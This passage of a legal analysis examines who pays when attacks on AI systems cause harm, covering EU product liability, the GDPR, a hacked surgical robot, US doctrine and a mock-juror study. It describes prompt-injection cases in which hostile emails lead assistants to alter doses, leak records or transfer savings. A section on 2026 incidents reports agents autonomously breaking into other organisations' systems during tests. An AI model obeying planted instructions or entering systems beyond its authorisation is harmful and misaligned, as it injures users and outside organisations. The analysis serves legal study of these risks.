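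The pedestrian first has to show that the car was defective, meaning less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider foreseeable use and cybersecurity requirements, among other things. A warning can't make a defective product safe, and the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective. The public can hardly be entitled to expect a complete defence against evasion, since none exists, so a single successful attack doesn't prove a defect. A court will have to decide how much resistance is enough, and it will probably look at the same test results and available safeguards that it would consider in a negligence case. But it will be judging the product rather than the company's conduct, so a developer that did its best still has to pay if the product was defective.

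The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A victim with a plausible case can have the court order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so breaches of Article 15 of the AI Act should help victims once that article applies. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, as it may with machine learning, the victim needs to show only that a defect is likely and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

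Article 8 of the directive lets victims claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the integrator, the company that built it into a product. Suppose a hostile email made the clinic's assistant change the dose in a referral, and a patient fell seriously ill. If the model itself was defective, the patient could claim from both the developer and the integrator, and Article 12 would let the patient collect the full amount from either. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the integrator's design, such as the optional approval step. An integrator can agree not to recover the money from a small software firm, but under Article 15 no contract or national law can limit what the patient receives.

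### Defects that nobody could discover

Article 11(1)(e) excuses a manufacturer if, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew.

This defence depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, and researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022. Nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely, but that doesn't help developers use the defence. It matters only to the earlier question of how much safety the public can expect.

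A new variant of a known attack is harder to judge. A developer might say that nobody could have discovered this trick. The victim would reply that the defect is the model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in its data, which the trick exploited. The victim's description seems better, because under the developer's, almost every successful attack could count as a new defect. The developer's defence would be more convincing for an entirely new kind of attack, as adversarial examples once were.

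The defence also becomes weaker with time. The relevant knowledge includes anything discovered while the manufacturer still controls the product, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. Once researchers have published a weakness, a company that hosts the model can't defend itself by saying the weakness was unknown at launch. The directive doesn't require security updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary one can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

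Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. A pedestrian injured by a car in its twelfth year on the road is generally too late to claim. This limit protects manufacturers from indefinite liability, but it is poorly suited to a danger that can grow as attack methods improve.

### The harms that the directive leaves out

Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover property used only for work or any data used for work. A privacy breach or a purely financial loss isn't enough on its own, and only people can claim, not companies. These limits leave out much of the harm that attacks on AI assistants cause.

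| Harm | Claim under the directive? | Claim under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian breaks a leg when a car misreads an altered sign | Yes, if the car was defective | No |
| A hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective and the family can't restore them for free | Possibly |
| An assistant emails a patient's records to a stranger | No, unless this causes a recognised psychological injury | Yes, if a breach of the GDPR caused harm |
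| A hijacked agent transfers someone's savings to a thief | No | Only if a breach of the GDPR caused the loss |
| An assistant leaks a company's business plans | No | No |

Under the directive, a family might recover the cost of restoring deleted photographs but not their stolen savings. EU payment law generally requires a bank to refund a payment the customer did not authorise, but the bank may argue that the customer authorised the agent.

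Lawmakers have a reason to be cautious about making developers pay for financial losses, which can spread much further than injuries. If an attack stops a company's payments for a day, its suppliers and their employees may lose money too, and a developer could owe compensation to thousands of people it had no way to identify. This reason is weak when a hijacked agent takes money directly from its own user.

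### Hackers and the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for material damage and for non-material damage, such as distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. The duty most relevant to attacks is in Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk. Companies may consider the state of the art and the cost of precautions, much as in a negligence case, and must test their measures regularly where appropriate.

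A Bulgarian case raised the question of whether an organization is liable when criminals leak the personal data it holds. In July 2019, the media reported that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken the necessary precautions and couldn't be liable for an attack by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

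The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the organisation that holds the data has to prove that its security was appropriate. To escape liability for an attack by outsiders, the organisation must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. According to the court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), fear of misuse can itself be non-material damage, though national courts must check that the fear is well founded.

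This is still liability for fault, but the company has to prove that it wasn't at fault. That suits AI systems, because a patient can't see how a developer tested its model. A developer that had run only fixed tests of old attacks would struggle to show that its security was appropriate, while one with good adaptive tests and strict permissions might succeed even though an attacker got through.

Who pays depends on each company's role. In the email case, the clinic is the controller because it decides how to use the patients' data. The integrator is probably a processor, which handles the data on the clinic's behalf. Under the GDPR chapter *Remedies, liability and penalties*, a processor is liable only if it breaks its own duties or ignores the controller's lawful instructions. Those duties include keeping data secure under Article 32, so a product that can send records to anyone could make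 the integrator liable. Under a provision reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, either company may have to pay the patient in full and can then recover the other's share. When an attacker extracts personal data from a model, the developer that chose the training data is probably the controller.

Compensation per person is usually small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be enough for a Facebook user who had lost control of their data when outsiders collected it from the site. Few people would sue alone for that amount, but if six million people each recovered €510, the total would be more than €3 billion. Victims of extraction also have to show that their data was involved, which is difficult when the only evidence is in the developer's records of its users' queries.

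### A hacked surgical robot

*Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) covers a more serious case, in which someone hacks a surgical robot in a Danish hospital and injures a patient, and nobody can identify the attacker. Denmark had no recorded case of this kind, so its conclusions are predictions about how the law would apply. The study also predates the new EU directive.

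If an attack on a surgical robot injured a patient in Denmark, a contract claim would fail because patients there have no contract with the hospital or the manufacturer. Under product liability, the patient could win without showing exactly how the attack worked. In 1939, the Danish Supreme Court held a seller of black treacle liable after a farmer's cattle died. Nobody could prove poisoning clinically, but only the animals that had eaten the treacle were affected. A patient might similarly rule out surgical mistakes and other causes, leaving the robot's poor security as the only explanation.

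Negligence would be harder to prove. In a 2011 case, Somali pirates captured a ship whose captain had failed to keep an adequate lookout. The crew sued, but the court found that the pirates would have succeeded anyway. A manufacturer could likewise admit carelessness but argue that better security would not have stopped the attack. It would also have a good defence if the attacker had taken control through the hospital's network, which is the hospital's responsibility. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that an overwhelming attack by a foreign state could excuse the manufacturer altogether. The new directive has no separate exception for such attacks, although their strength could affect whether a court considers the robot defective.

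The patient's easiest option is to apply to Denmark's Patient Compensation Association rather than sue. The association pays people whose injuries were most likely caused by a failure of medical equipment, whether the robot broke down or a criminal hacked it. The patient applies online, and the association collects the evidence. The payments are comparable to those from a successful lawsuit, and the regions that run public hospitals pay the compensation for injuries there.

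For an injured patient, publicly funded compensation is clearly better than years of argument over computer logs. But it gives the manufacturer less reason to improve its security. A state could correct this by charging manufacturers according to how often their machines fail. The new directive allows compensation schemes for people who can't recover because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, and it recommends against funding them from public revenue. A similar scheme could work for self-driving cars, where injuries are easy to verify, but would be harder to run for leaked data, where many victims don't know they have a claim.

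### Why American courts rarely decide

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR or the new directive. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a workshop of security and legal experts, explains why American courts rarely rule on who is liable for insecure software. A court may find that the company owed the victim no duty of care. The economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. When customers sue in contract, the terms often disclaim any promise of security.

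In federal court, victims also need standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other companies could seek damages over the error. Someone whose medical record could be extracted from a model, but hasn't been, would probably face the same problem.

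Musser and colleagues argue that the lack of decided cases has kept clear standards from developing. So companies have little guidance on how much security the law requires, and victims' lawyers can't predict whether a case is worth bringing. A pedestrian hurt in an attack is in a much better position than someone who lost only money, because a broken leg is a concrete injury and the economic loss rule doesn't apply.

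Courts now have more benchmarks for judging a developer's precautions than in 2018, when Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues published *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*. They considered a consumer drone that crashes after an adversarial example fools it. They noted that courts had generally not held software companies liable for attacks under product liability, and that the industry had no standard practice for dealing with adversarial examples. Today a court could look at the European security standard, published adaptive tests and the safeguards that competitors use.

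Recent American cases and laws have done little for victims of attacks:

- In May 2025, a federal judge let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so nobody decided whether the design was defective. The case didn't involve an attack.
- Since January 2026, a California law has prevented companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.
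- A 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers, but only in discrimination cases about certain automated decisions.
- The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no American state had adopted strict liability for AI products by November 2026.

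How courts divide fault can matter as much as whether they find any. Suppose a jury values a victim's loss at $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to an attacker nobody can find, 20% to the developer and 10% to the deployer. In a state where each company pays only its own share, the victim recovers $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full $100,000 from either company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, supports a narrower rule, under which anyone liable for failing to protect a person against a specific intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. Without one of these rules, a victim whose attacker can't be found recovers less as the attacker's share of the fault grows.

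### How mock jurors treat the machine

Jurors may also blame the AI system, which has no money. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an online experiment with 199 Americans. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

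Of the 190 participants who passed attention checks on both cases, 36% blamed the AI in at least one. The table shows how three people who at first divided fault the same way in the manuscript case responded when they could no longer blame the AI.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
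| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

Participant A moved all the AI's blame to the deployer. Participant B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Participant C moved all the AI's blame, and some of the deployer's, to the victim and the user. In most American states, a victim's own fault reduces their compensation, so on a loss of $100,000, participant C's change would cost the victim $15,000.

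Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage", and how common it is depends on the comparison. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved some of that blame to the victim, the user or both instead of the deployer. But this count treats participant B's answer as leakage too. Measured against a proportional increase, the figure was 27%.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. One worry is that sympathetic jurors would then find a rich company slightly at fault just so the victim could collect everything from it. In the last part of the experiment, some participants learned about legal rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes the payment. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who learned about other rules. The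 worry therefore seems exaggerated, though real jurors discuss a case together and may see a badly injured victim in the courtroom.

The proposal wouldn't help when the blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. The experiment also covered only unintentional harm, so it can't show how jurors would treat a hacker. They might put most of the blame on the hacker, which would make joint and several liability matter even more.

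### When nobody attacked the system

Much of the 2026 debate was about AI models that caused harm on their own. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems during tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving agents led to renewed calls for European liability rules, including for harm during testing.

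When a model acts on its own, no criminal shares the blame, and the company running it usually had more control than anyone else. The case for making that company pay is therefore stronger than when a stranger attacks a well-protected product. Incidents of this kind show that agents can do serious damage, but they are poor evidence of how often attackers hijack agents.

The two kinds of harm can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If an agent deletes someone's files, the cause could be a hidden instruction or the agent's own mistake, and a company may prefer to blame an unknown attacker. Under the new directive, the cause would matter little as long as the product was defective, so victims would no longer have to reconstruct an attack to be paid.

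The directive is less useful for accidents in testing, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. If an experimental agent damages an organisation's computers, the organisation can't claim under the directive anyway, because only individuals can.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have still required fault but made claims easier to prove, mainly by giving victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Because it relied on national law, it could have helped with some losses that the product directive excludes, such as stolen money. It would have helped less with an ordinary AI office assistant, which isn't a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law.

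In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and asked for a law that also covers development and testing. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

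Kokalari's reply leaves out compensation. The AI Act sets rules for companies, but it gives an injured person no right to payment. The phone charger is a good comparison for a model that causes harm on its own but a worse one for an attack, in which someone deliberately tricks the model. For injuries, the new product directive already does what van Sparrentak wants. The remaining gaps are stolen money, some other losses without physical injury, and accidents before release.

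### Whether developers should pay without fault

The email assistant from the Hand test example shows what strict liability would change. In the table, a strictly liable developer pays for every successful attack, a simplification that goes further than the EU directive.

| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Expected yearly losses | Developer's total under negligence | Developer's total under strict liability |
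|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | Up to $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Filter | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Filter and reviewer | $400,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

Using only the filter costs the developer the least under either rule, so strict liability doesn't make the product safer here. It shifts the remaining $200,000 a year in losses from the victims to the developer, which can pass them on to customers by raising the price.

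Strict liability can still improve safety in other ways. If someone invents an $80,000 reviewer that prevents $100,000 in losses, a strictly liable developer will want it immediately. Under negligence, the developer gains from buying it only if a court would notice that it was missing. Strict liability also discourages products that do more harm than good. If the assistant earned $300,000 a year before these costs, the developer would keep $100,000 under negligence while its victims lost $200,000. Under strict liability, the developer would lose money and probably withdraw the product.

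Negligence is fairer than strict liability to a developer that took every reasonable security precaution but was unlucky. Strict liability may also do little to deter a small company. A start-up with $500,000 in assets can't pay a $5 million claim, so the larger sum adds little deterrence, and most of the victims' losses go uncompensated.

Insurance could solve this problem. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. But exploding bottles are mostly independent accidents, whereas one attack can hit everyone who uses the same model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year, for an expected total of $100,000. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $200,000. If one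 weakness affects all the customers, the insurer will owe nothing in most years but $10 million about once a century.

An insurer has to keep much more money in reserve for such a risk, so it will charge more, cap its payments or refuse cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business policies. Requiring every developer to buy insurance could therefore keep small companies out of the market. For the largest attacks, a shared fund might be more realistic, with each developer contributing according to its sales and security record.

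Open models complicate liability further because a developer can't repair copies that other people run. The EU directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, which protects students and volunteers. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. Someone who substantially modifies a commercial model and then markets it becomes its manufacturer. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is probably acting commercially, and a licence that restricts how people may use the model may not count as open-source. Strict liability could discourage these companies from publishing their models' weights, which would harm clinics and researchers who benefit from them. Under negligence, a court could consider those benefits when deciding whether the release was careless.

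Strict liability is easiest to defend for physical injuries to bystanders, who gain little from the product and can't protect themselves. Injuries are also easier to verify and value than a loss of privacy. For leaked data, the GDPR's approach seems a better compromise, because victims don't have to prove fault and developers don't have to pay for attacks they could not reasonably have prevented. Users who lose money have the weakest protection, although theft through a hijacked agent is among the most foreseeable results of prompt injection. A law could make the company that sells the agent refund such thefts up to a fixed amount, as banks often do for card fraud. This would protect most users and give the company's insurer a limit to plan for.
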